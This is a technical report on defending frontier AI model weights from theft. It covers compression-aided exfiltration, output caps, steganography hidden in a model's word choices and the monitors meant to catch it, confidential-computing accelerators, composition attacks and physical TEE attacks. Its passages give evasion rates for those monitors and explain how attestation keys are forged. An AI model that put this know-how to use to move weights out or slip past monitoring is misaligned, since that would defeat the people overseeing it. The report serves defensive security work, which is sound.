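A thief may be able to shrink a model much further than RAND assumed. Companies compress models to run them cheaply, so the compressed version has to work quickly and well. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it afterwards. The researchers reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 1.6%. A model with random starting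 weights, given the same retraining, did no better than guessing, so the ability must have come from the compressed weights.

Brown and colleagues say that 16-fold to 100-fold compression is possible. They came close to the lower figure with a 14-fold reduction, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. The evidence for the upper figure is weaker. It comes mainly from measuring how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals, and a close match doesn't prove that the repaired model would work well. Nobody has published a test of how well a repaired frontier model works. The saving is also smaller for a model that already uses 4-bit weights, such as Kimi K3, which would shrink from 1.56 TB to about 400 GB at 1.15 bits per weight.

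The table shows how long it would take to steal the 1 TB model under different limits.

| Permitted output | 250 GB (4 bits per weight) | 62 GB (4 bits, a quarter of the weights) | 10 GB (100-fold compression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 71 years | 18 years | 3 years |
| 5% of the file size a year | 5 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 50 GB a month | 5 months | 38 days | 6 days |

A shorter theft is also harder to catch. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing in *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a 200-day theft succeeds about 13% of the time. Compressing the model 16-fold shortens the theft to 12.5 days and raises its chance of success to about 88%.

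Brown and colleagues also tested defences, including ways to make weights harder to compress. They preferred a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a stolen copy, because it is cheap and fairly hard to remove. But the owner needs access to the copy to check for the pattern, and is unlikely to get it if a foreign state is running the model in secret. A lower output cap is more useful against such a thief, if the company can work with less output.

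### Why public services don't fit

A cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it, which is not the case for a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a company needs other controls where it doesn't hold.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used the example of a 1 TB model that sends its customers 1,000 GB of text a day, or 250 billion tokens at about four bytes per token. Such a service sends out as much data each day as its weights contain, and a cap of 50 GB a month would block all but about one part in 600 of its traffic. Separate caps on each server wouldn't help much, because an attacker who controls 10,000 servers can take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. The traffic figure is a round assumption, not taken from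 any company's records, but even with a hundredth of that traffic, the service would send six times as much as the cap allows.

The problem is milder for a model that only does research inside the company. Fifty gigabytes a month is enough for about 48 AI agents that each write 100 tokens a second around the clock, but a company that is automating its research will want many more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the outgoing data. The enclave can delete the model's long private reasoning and release only the conclusion, or combine many results into one summary. The protected model can also write only the plan for an experiment and leave the rest to weaker models outside the enclave, whose output doesn't count towards the cap.

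### Checking that answers are genuine

If the defender can't keep outgoing traffic small, they can try to reduce how much stolen data it can carry. An attacker who controls a server can hide data in the word choices of its answers, a technique called steganography. The answers still read normally, so filters that look for strange text miss them.

Rinberg and colleagues proposed checking each answer against what the model should have written. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same answer. In their design, a gateway records the prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server repeats the calculation for a secret random sample. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because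 the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

The comparison is not exact because two uncompromised machines sometimes produce different tokens. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In the experiments, this affected about 2% of tokens, and an attacker can hide data in those differences.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for stolen data, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. They expect real attackers to manage much less than this limit. In their example, the limit lengthens the theft of the 1 TB model from one day to more than 200 days. But the example assumes that the attacker takes the full terabyte. At 5 GB a day (0.5% of 1,000 GB), stealing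 RAND's effective 62 GB would take less than two weeks.

The method also works only if the attacker hasn't reached the checking server, can't alter the records, and has no other way to get data out, such as a side channel. The checking server must have its own copy of the weights, so it's another machine to defend.

A second difficulty is deciding when to raise the alarm. A patient attacker changes so little in each answer that none looks suspicious on its own, but an alarm that reacts to every mismatched token will eventually go off on an honest server. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatched token, depending on the model.

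The monitor keeps a score of the evidence that the server is dishonest, starting at 1. Each answer with an unusual mismatch multiplies the score by more than one, and each answer without one may reduce it. The multipliers are set so that the score is not expected to grow if the server is honest. A gambler who starts with $1 in a game with no expected gain has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, so the monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 200. Allowing for errors in measuring normal behaviour, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the prompts and the software stay similar to those used for the measurements.

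The monitor caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 detector, set to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. It missed all of these attacks and raised an alarm on every honest stream of answers. Rinberg and colleagues had left the alarm rule to each company, so this rule may have caused the failure, rather than their scores.

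Attackers who know the seed can make their changes look more like normal noise. The monitor still caught all of those who hid 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but it caught none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits. At that rate, an attacker could take almost 1 GB a day from a daily output of 250 billion tokens, or 62 GB in a little over two months. However, each test covered only 250 answers, and a large service produces millions a day, which would give the monitor much more evidence.

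Even a leak this slow can carry a 256-bit encryption key in fewer than 9,000 tokens. A thief with the key then needs only to steal an encrypted disk in transit between two enclaves. The keys therefore need to be stored in hardware that the servers answering questions can't read.

### The dispute over output limits

RAND reported a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought a company could adopt them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would do severe harm.

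People may disagree about the harm partly because they are picturing different systems. A limit that would shut down a public chatbot may be tolerable for a model with a few hundred internal users. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the Task Force's co-lead, listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models at all under SL5. The 2026 draft allows it for internal research. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted outgoing bandwidth limits for a model it sells to the public.

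The sceptics are right that a cap on outgoing data protects only large files. A research idea may be a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart said, and no practical limit would stop that from leaving. RAND warned that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A 10-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 5 GB, which could leave in three days under RAND's SL5 cap. But the supporters have the better case for a very large model that only employees use. Copying out its weights under the cap would take months or years, and this protection doesn't depend on finding every flaw in the software.

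### Training across several sites

The limits are hardest to reconcile with training one model at several sites. In ordinary training, each group of machines computes adjustments to the weights from its share of the data, and the groups combine them before the next step, usually within seconds. One set of adjustments is about as large as the model. For Kimi K3 at 16 bits per parameter, that is 5.6 TB, which would take more than nine years to send at 50 GB a month.

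Disks can easily carry that much data. A van that delivers 5.6 TB once a day matches a connection of about 500 megabits per second. But with daily deliveries, sites that used to combine their work thousands of times a day would do so only once, and their versions of the model would drift apart in between.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest the daily exchange for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The machines spend much of their time generating attempts, so they need to exchange adjustments less often. No one has shown that a frontier model can be trained this way with a day between exchanges. The exchanges would also break RAND's rule on the capacity of storage devices, and every delivery would give a saboteur a chance to alter the model. Until someone solves these problems, a company that follows the draft can train a protected model only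 with the power and chips it can fit on one site.

### Encrypted links after December 2026

Using two encryptors from different makers protects against a flaw in one maker's product, but not against a mathematical flaw in an algorithm that both devices use.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had helped them separately find flaws of this second kind in some of the cryptography used on the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The flaws don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

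The vulnerable part of an encrypted link is probably the public-key cryptography, because that is what the post-quantum standards replace. Two devices typically use it to agree on a secret key over an open line, then encrypt the data with a faster method such as AES, which uses that shared key. AES has held up better so far. *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but only on a research version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling, while the real cipher has at least ten. A disk encrypted with AES is therefore probably safe, as long as the key didn't travel over a vulnerable link.

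Old traffic is a bigger worry than new traffic, because a company can't re-encrypt what a spy has already recorded. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A developer that has sent weights between data centres over ordinary encrypted links has to consider that someone may have kept a copy. Even an outdated copy could still be misused. The rule about disks also helps here, because if weights never cross a long-distance line, a spy who records the line and breaks the encryption gets research and the model's answers but not its weights.

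On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Cryptographers quoted in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* said the attack was very far from practical and companies should continue to switch to the new standards, because older methods such as RSA are much easier for a quantum computer to break. One of them, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, recommended combining several systems. For an SL5 link, this could mean using two encryptors with different mathematics as well as different makers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judged readiness by how quickly an organisation can replace an algorithm rather than by its trust in any one algorithm.

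An algorithm built into hardware is hard to replace. The NSA's advice of 2 December, summarised in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, gave priority to the signatures that devices use to recognise genuine firmware, because owners may be unable to change them after purchase. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The rule doesn't cover an AI company's own network, and FIPS 140-3 certification doesn't by itself guarantee such algorithms, so a company buying encryptors and chips now for an SL5 site in 2028 has to ask for them. The signatures matter as much as the secrecy of the links, because an attacker who can forge them could get his own program accepted inside a Weight Enclave.

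## AI accelerators that keep weights secret from the host computer

Limiting outgoing data slows theft, but an attacker who controls the host can still read the weights. Confidential inference prevents this by using confidential computing to run the model, so the host handles only encrypted weights.

### How confidential inference works

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a reference design. It assumes that the attacker controls every machine and network involved, except the protected region inside the chip. It also assumes that the model's owner, the customer and the cloud company don't trust one another. At an SL5 site, one company may play all three roles, in which case it distrusts its own host machines and the people who administer them.

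The owner first encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary storage. The machine that encrypts them has to be trustworthy, because it handles the unencrypted weights. The owner can then destroy any unencrypted copies, or train the model inside a TEE so that none exist outside it.

The host then fetches the encrypted file. Nobody has to trust the host to keep the file secret, because the host can't read it. It can still interrupt the service by deleting or damaging the file.

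Next, the protected region starts up and loads a program that will decrypt the weights and run the model. This program contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it. As each piece of software loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs these hashes with a private key that traces back to its manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The attestation also includes a new public key, whose matching private key exists only inside the protected region. At this step the owner trusts the manufacturer to have kept its signing keys secret and the chip to hash the software correctly.

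The attestation goes to a key service, a separate system that can unlock the key to the weights. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of programs the owner has approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the new public key and sends it back through the host, which can't decrypt it. The owner has to trust the key service and everyone who can change its rules. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a cloud provider runs the key service, and an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can change the rules to gain access and decrypt the stored weights without attacking a chip.

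For SL4 and SL5, RAND proposes generating the key inside a TEE and keeping it there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key service must then run inside a TEE too. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a service running in one would have to hold the key in the memory of a machine that never switches off. For especially dangerous models, they suggest disconnecting the key service except when a machine needs to load the weights.

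The owner also has to keep the list of approved programs up to date. If the owner replaces a flawed program but forgets to withdraw approval for the old version, an attacker can start that version. Its attestation is genuine, so the key service releases the key, and the attacker can then exploit the flaw.

Once the key arrives, the protected region decrypts the weights and runs the model. Security then depends on the chip's isolation and on the program running inside it. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, and a bug in the program can leak the weights even if the hardware is sound. Auditors can read the source code, but the chip runs a compiled version, and an attacker who has broken into the build system could insert malicious code during compilation. One way to detect this is a reproducible build, in which several parties independently compile the same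 source and confirm that they get identical files.

Finally, the protected region encrypts the answer and sends it out. The encryption mostly protects the customer's privacy. To protect the weights, the program must send out nothing except the answer.

The accelerator can do all the decrypting itself, so the host only forwards data and needs no TEE. Alternatively, a TEE on the host's processor can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for a second TEE on the accelerator. This adds the processor, and often a whole operating system inside its TEE, to the trusted computing base. If the accelerator has no TEE, the operator can attach it to the processor's TEE, but the weights may then cross the link between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this fallback "is not airtight".

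### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even if the attacker has taken over the host, tapped the wires between chips or physically attacked the chip.

Each accelerator needs a hardware root of trust, which consists of an identity key that the manufacturer builds in and storage for other keys that the host can't read. The accelerator uses its identity key to sign attestations. Accelerators that work together must also authenticate one another directly, because a compromised host might otherwise introduce a fake one. Every accelerator must check its firmware when it starts and reject anything the manufacturer hasn't signed, because the firmware implements the other protections and an attacker who can replace it can switch them off.

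The accelerator must also control access to its own memory. Normally a host can read and write this memory directly, which is fast but exposes all of it to a compromised host. The draft SL5 standard requires the accelerator to block the host from sensitive regions in a way that no host setting can override. The accelerator must do this before it decrypts anything, and must finish encrypting the results before it restores access.

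Links between accelerators need encryption as well, and code needs signatures down to the level of single operations, such as a matrix multiplication.

Tamper protection has to cover every place where the weights are unencrypted, including the computing cores and the accelerator's memory, not only the small part that stores keys. A chip might, for example, erase its data when it detects tampering, but Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose the mechanism based on its own risk assessment. Before accepting a delivery, the company tests a sample of the chips to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

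NVIDIA's experience suggests that it takes about four years to get features like these into a chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an early 2026 blog post by elsiejang1, reports that NVIDIA began researching the technology for GPUs around 2019 because one customer asked for it. The first GPU with the feature shipped in July 2023. At that pace, a company that requests new features in late 2026 would get them around the end of 2030, after the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Improvements to existing features may be quicker. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

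### What current chips offer

NVIDIA is furthest ahead among the large suppliers. Its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, introduced confidential computing on GPUs. A Hopper GPU keeps other software out of its memory but doesn't encrypt the contents during computation. According to elsiejang1, some control data also stays readable, and the timing of memory transfers could leak information. When several Hopper GPUs work together, the system assigns the whole group to one customer and treats the links between them as private. This keeps out other customers but not someone who can tap the links.

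The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links and the connection to the host's processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestations from both the GPU and the processor's TEE are checked. This two-TEE arrangement is the main gap that Thiergart and colleagues identify, because Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the processor's TEE, while the draft requires the accelerator to control them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) notes that on servers with eight B300 GPUs, the host also still runs the software that manages the switches between the GPUs.

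NVIDIA launched its Rubin generation in January 2026. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of equipment, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA calls it the first trusted execution environment to span a rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that it would be available from the second half of 2026. This encryption makes wiretaps much less useful, but the CPUs are still part of the protected region, so the design keeps the dependence criticized in the SL5 draft.

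Buyers also have difficulty checking NVIDIA's work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the Hopper system, had to reconstruct how the parts fit together because NVIDIA leaves many details undocumented. It found that most components are closed, either built into the GPU or available only as compiled programs. This conflicts with RAND's SL5 benchmark, which calls for formal verification of key hardware, because outsiders can't verify a design they can't see.

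Other suppliers offer less on the chip itself. Google's TPU v7 has a root of trust and checks its firmware at startup, but a Google representative told an industry workshop in October 2025 that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing. Amazon isolates its servers with its Nitro system, which can check a machine's software before releasing the key to the weights, but its Trainium accelerators have no memory encryption of their own, judging by public documents. AMD can extend the protection of a CPU's TEE to its Instinct GPUs over an encrypted link, but the GPUs have no TEE of their own.

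The table compares these chips with Ascend-CC, a research design that Thiergart and colleagues consider promising. A dash marks an accelerator without a protected mode of its own.

| Accelerator | Protected region | Relies on the processor's TEE | Links between accelerators | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | GPU and processor TEE | Yes | Unencrypted, reserved for one customer | Small for computation, larger for data transfers |
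| NVIDIA Blackwell | GPU and processor TEE | Yes | Encrypted | Some loss when serving language models |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Whole rack | Processors are inside the region | Encrypted | Almost none, according to NVIDIA |
| Google TPU | None on the chip | – | – | – |
| AWS Trainium | None on the chip | – | – | – |
| AMD Instinct | Processor TEE, extended to the GPU | Yes | – | – |
| Ascend-CC (research) | Accelerator only | No | Not tested | Under 0.1% for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters |

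NVIDIA's estimate for Rubin comes from its own product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*. For Hopper, *The Serialized Bridge* cites several independent measurements that consistently show that a model that spends most of its time calculating runs at close to full speed, and that the losses come from moving data between the processor and the GPU. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the workload, and a single percentage for a chip would be misleading.

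A company could also put protection outside the accelerator. In *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues propose a separate controller chip that controls all traffic to accelerators that lack a TEE and attests on their behalf. Their prototype slowed AI, database and file-storage workloads by 1.5% to 5% on average. The AI tests used image-recognition networks, which are much smaller than frontier language models. The scheme needs a secure physical enclosure around the accelerators, because an attacker could otherwise bypass the controller by connecting to them directly.

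### Ascend-CC

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues at Huawei and ETH Zurich (2024) showed in *Ascend-CC* that an accelerator can keep a model secret without a TEE on the host. They modified the firmware and supporting software of Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI chip for data centres, without changing the hardware. They expect the approach to work on GPUs and TPUs, because those chips also run a model as a queue of separate tasks.

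The host copies the encrypted model into the chip's memory and instructs the chip to run it. The chip's firmware removes the host's access to that memory, waits for confirmation, and only then decrypts the weights. If the host interrupts the process, the confirmation never arrives and the weights stay encrypted. After the model has run, the chip encrypts the answer and lets the host copy it. The chip then erases the customer's input and accepts the next one. The weights remain decrypted and inaccessible to the host for the whole session.

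The protection adds little running time because the chip decrypts the weights once and afterwards handles only short inputs and answers. With GPT-Neo, a small model of 125 million parameters, it added 16% to the running time for a 50-token input but only 0.91% for an input of about 2,000 tokens. For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the measured increase was generally less than 0.1%, because the calculation takes much longer than the encryption.

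Decrypting the weights makes a model take longer to load. Decryption reached at most 6.1 GB per second, so filling the chip's 32 GB of memory would take at least five seconds. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would need 49 of these chips, but they could all decrypt their shares at the same time. Even at a quarter of the top decryption speed, the delay would be about 20 seconds per load.

These tests were much simpler than running a frontier model. Each used a single chip that handled one request at a time, so the researchers did not measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between chips. They also excluded side channels. Removing the host from the trusted computing base makes the security of the accelerator's software more important. The Ascend chip has a control processor that runs a minimal version of Linux, and a flaw there could expose the weights, as a flaw in the host would on an ordinary server.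 The team argues informally that the design is secure but does not prove it.

Encrypting all data that enters and leaves the chip doesn't protect it well enough for SL5, though Dhar and colleagues also claim that this stops a cloud company with physical access from compromising it. The weights are unencrypted in the chip's memory, and an OC5 attacker might get them by opening the package or measuring the chip's power use. The SL5 draft requires tamper protection for that memory, and Ascend-CC adds none.

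An earlier design for Graphcore chips excluded the host by turning the whole model into a single encrypted program in advance. Dhar and colleagues considered this design impractical because it needed major hardware changes and kept researchers from using the chip interactively. The second problem would matter less at SL5 because the draft bans interactive coding in Weight Enclaves.

### Composition attacks

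Signed code alone doesn't keep the weights secret, because the host usually still decides which operations an accelerator runs, in what order and on what data. In a composition attack, a compromised host combines approved operations that are harmless individually but leak the weights when used together.

The most common operation in a neural network multiplies a matrix of weights *W* by an input *x*. If *x* is a 1 followed by zeros, the result is the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 to the second place gives the second column, and so on. In normal use this reveals little, because the result goes straight into the next layer and only the model's final answer leaves the chip. But a host that can run a single multiplication and copy out the result can collect the weights column by column. A signature check would approve both operations, because every model needs them.

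Encrypting the output doesn't always protect the weights either. Dhar and colleagues describe a host that makes the chip copy some of the weights into a customer's results. The host can't read those results, but the customer can, and may be working with the attacker.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial accelerators have no mechanism against this. One remedy, used by Ascend-CC, is to approve whole sequences of tasks. The model's owner lists the operations in order and computes a cryptographic code from the list that nobody can forge without a secret key. When the host asks the chip to run the model, the firmware first locks the memory holding the task queue so the host can't change it. It then checks the queue against the code and stops if the host has added, removed or rearranged anything. The chip decrypts the weights only after the queue passes this check.

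The other remedy is to give the host fewer pieces to combine. A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator, and a fused kernel performs many operations without returning intermediate results. If the company allows only a few large kernels and verifies that they can't leak the weights alone or in combination, the host can't stop partway through and copy an intermediate result. A set of 100 separate operations can form a million sequences of three, while five fused kernels can form only 125. However, attacks could use longer sequences, and a kernel that does more is harder to check.

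Fused kernels are probably the more realistic choice for the next few years, because a company can write them without the chip manufacturer's help. Approved sequences need firmware changes that the manufacturer has to make or sign. However, engineers would have to rewrite and verify fused kernels whenever the model's design changed, and they couldn't rely on the large libraries of general-purpose operations that most AI software uses.

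Either remedy suits a finished model better than one under study. Running a finished model repeats nearly the same calculation for every token, so a company can approve it once. The calculations used in training and fine-tuning change more often. Interpretability research is the hardest case, because researchers want to choose an input and see what one layer produces, which is also what the attacker in the example wants. Thiergart and colleagues list whether both remedies are feasible for such work as an open question. An approved interpretability program could return summaries instead of raw results, and the enclave's output limit would still slow any leak that the reviewers missed.

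### Physical attacks on server processors

Dependence on the processor's TEE became a more serious weakness in 2025. Server processors encrypt the data they write to main memory, so someone who taps the wires can't simply read it. Two groups of university researchers got around this encryption with interposers, devices that fit between a memory module and its slot. They attacked Intel's two TEEs, SGX and TDX, and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

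| Attack | What the researchers broke | Memory type | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP | DDR4 | About $50 |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX, including its attestation keys | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | DDR5, the newer standard | Under $1,000 |

The costs come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), SecurityWeek and the TEE.fail researchers. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM also interferes with it. The Battering RAM device behaves normally until someone switches it on, and can then corrupt protected memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025).

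The attacks work because current server TEEs use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. Someone watching the traffic can see when a value repeats and gradually learn to recognise certain values. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Poster*, a short account of TEE.fail, that Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers had stronger protection. Intel gave this up in its server processors to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The method works on data with few possible values, so the weights are probably a poor target, but cryptographic keys are a much better one.

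TEE.fail weakened attestation the most. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a statement that any machine was a genuine, protected Intel server. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and they ran AI workloads without a TEE while passing NVIDIA's checks. They could forge the processor's evidence that the GPU belonged to a protected machine, so they didn't have to break NVIDIA's chip.

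The vendors haven't disputed that the attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD takes the same view. According to SC Media, neither company planned to issue a fix. Intel has told the researchers that it can't update the memory encryption of existing processors, so a real fix requires new hardware.

This position is defensible for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly worries about hackers and other customers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in a guarded data centre are harder to attack, because someone has to install the interposer. But the position doesn't meet RAND's requirements, which include protection against physical attacks from SL4 upwards. The equipment is within the $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's weakest class of attacker. At an SL5 site, the building and its staff keep such attackers out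 by denying them access to the machine. A company therefore can't count the TEE and the guards as two independent layers against someone standing at the server.

Guards also can't prevent every use of these attacks, because an attacker can extract an attestation key from a processor he has bought himself. If he later takes over a host inside the target's network, he can use that key to pass the host off as a protected machine. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would then give him the key that decrypts the weights. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the service accept only specific processors that the company knows are in a secure place. This is easier for an SL5 operator than for most cloud customers, because the operator owns its machines and can record each one on arrival. The safeguard fails if the attacker reached one of the listed processors before delivery or during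 a repair.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, which date from 2021, using only software and no physical access. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so a thief who has it can make an insecure processor appear fully updated. The vendors' argument about physical access doesn't apply to this attack, because the main purpose of a TEE is to protect against a hostile host. The result applies to one older generation, which a company can refuse to use, but it still supports the SL5 draft's requirement for accelerators that don't rely on the host's processor. Those accelerators would also have root secrets, though, and flaws that exposed them would be just as damaging.

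## What a formally verified microkernel proves

Commercial accelerators can't yet keep weights secret without the host's help, so the host's operating system often remains in the trusted computing base. Its most critical part is the kernel, which has full control of the processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) points out that any kernel bug can do arbitrary damage, because nothing else in the machine can contain it. The same is true of a kernel bug in an accelerator that shuts out the host but runs its own small Linux, such as Huawei's Ascend chip.

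One option is a kernel small enough to prove correct. The main example is seL4, which researchers in Sydney began developing in the 2000s. It has about 10,000 lines of verified code and machine-checked proofs that it isolates programs from one another. No other general-purpose kernel has proofs as extensive, but seL4's proofs depend on assumptions that do not hold on an ordinary AI server.

### Why Linux is a poor base

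The first test version of Linux 7.2 had about 42.6 million lines in June 2026 (sk, *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). More than half of Linux consists of drivers, which operate particular devices (Leemhuis, *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*). The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines. A server uses only a small part of this code, but the drivers it uses run inside the kernel with full privileges. A flaw in the network card's driver can therefore expose the weights as easily as a flaw in the code that manages memory.

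The Linux kernel's maintainers record flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A table posted by Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh), who maintains the stable releases, lists 3,069 entries for flaws fixed in 2024 and 2,421 for 2025. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026) gives 2,308 for the first half of 2026. AI tools account for much of the rise. TechSpot (2026) reports an average of about 500 entries per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19 and more than 1,500 for Linux 7.2. The next release would pass 2,000 if the trend continues, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026).

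These totals make Linux look worse than it is. Its maintainers report almost every fix, because they can't know how people use the code, while Kroah-Hartman says companies such as Apple and Microsoft report only the flaws they rate as serious. Most of the entries are low-priority or concern obsolete hardware. In a mailing-list message, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Greg KH, 2026), he estimated that about 10% affect code that a normal system uses.

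But a tenth of 2,308 is still about 230 flaws in six months, or more than one a day. A Weight Enclave runs only tested and signed programs, so its operator would have to test and sign new kernels constantly or keep running one with published flaws. Some of the flaws had been in Linux for years, and a state with good tools may have found them first. Kroah-Hartman expects the clean-up to take at least 18 months. AI may eventually leave Linux with far fewer flaws, but each release also brings new code, such as the roughly 563,000 additional lines between versions 7.1 and 7.2.

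Techzine's *Het regent Linux-kwetsbaarheden* describes how an attacker with limited access to a machine can use a 732-byte script to exploit a single flaw, Copy Fail, and escape from a container (a common way of separating programs on one server). Attackers exploited the flaw before many operators had installed the fix. It was caused by faulty logic, not a memory error, so rewriting the code in a memory-safe language would probably not have prevented it.

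### Permissions that programs can't forge

A microkernel keeps only a few functions in privileged code. The seL4 microkernel only runs threads, divides up memory, passes messages, delivers signals from devices, and manages permissions. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, so an attacker who takes over a driver gets only the driver's permissions.

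These permissions are called capabilities. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, with a set of rights over it, such as reading but not writing. The kernel stores all capabilities in its own memory. A program can use one only by giving the kernel the capability's address in that program's list, and the kernel rejects any address that holds no capability, so programs cannot forge capabilities. A program can pass on a copy of a capability with fewer rights, and whoever created the copies can revoke them.

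Suppose a host runs three programs. One uses the weights, another checks the answers before they leave the host, and the third is the network driver. When the machine starts, an initial program holds every capability, hands them out as planned, and then deletes itself. The driver gets a capability to read the page where the checker puts approved answers, but none for the memory that holds the weights. An attacker who controls the driver can make any kernel call, but none will reach that memory.

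Linux has about 4,000 times as many lines as seL4, partly because seL4 keeps drivers and network software outside the kernel. The system still needs that software, and moving it out of the kernel doesn't make it less buggy. But it does mean that only the kernel and the few programs that hold capabilities to the weights could leak them.

### The chain of proofs

The oldest proof, from 2009, concerns functional correctness, which means that the kernel does what its specification says. The specification describes in mathematical terms what every kernel call should do, but not how. The proof shows that

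results(C code, *s*, *e*) ⊆ results(specification, *s*, *e*)

for every starting state *s* and every sequence of events *e*. In words, the code never does anything that the specification doesn't allow. The team proved this in two steps, first from the specification to a detailed design and then from the design to the C code. A proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL checked the reasoning. The result rules out whole families of errors, such as buffer overflows, because the specification never allows them.

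The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, people found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the multicore version. The project is judging its own work, but the contrast is good evidence that the proofs kept functional defects out of the verified code.

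A second proof shows that the machine code the processor runs matches the meaning of the C code, so the operator does not have to trust the compiler that translated it. Automated tools compare the compiler's output with the C code, and the comparison would fail if a sabotaged compiler had put a backdoor into the kernel. This is valuable against a state, which might attack a compiler to reach everyone who uses it.

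The team next proved two security properties. The first is integrity, which means that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. The second is that, if the operator sets up the system suitably, no program's authority grows, so the plan for handing out capabilities remains an upper limit on what each program can do.

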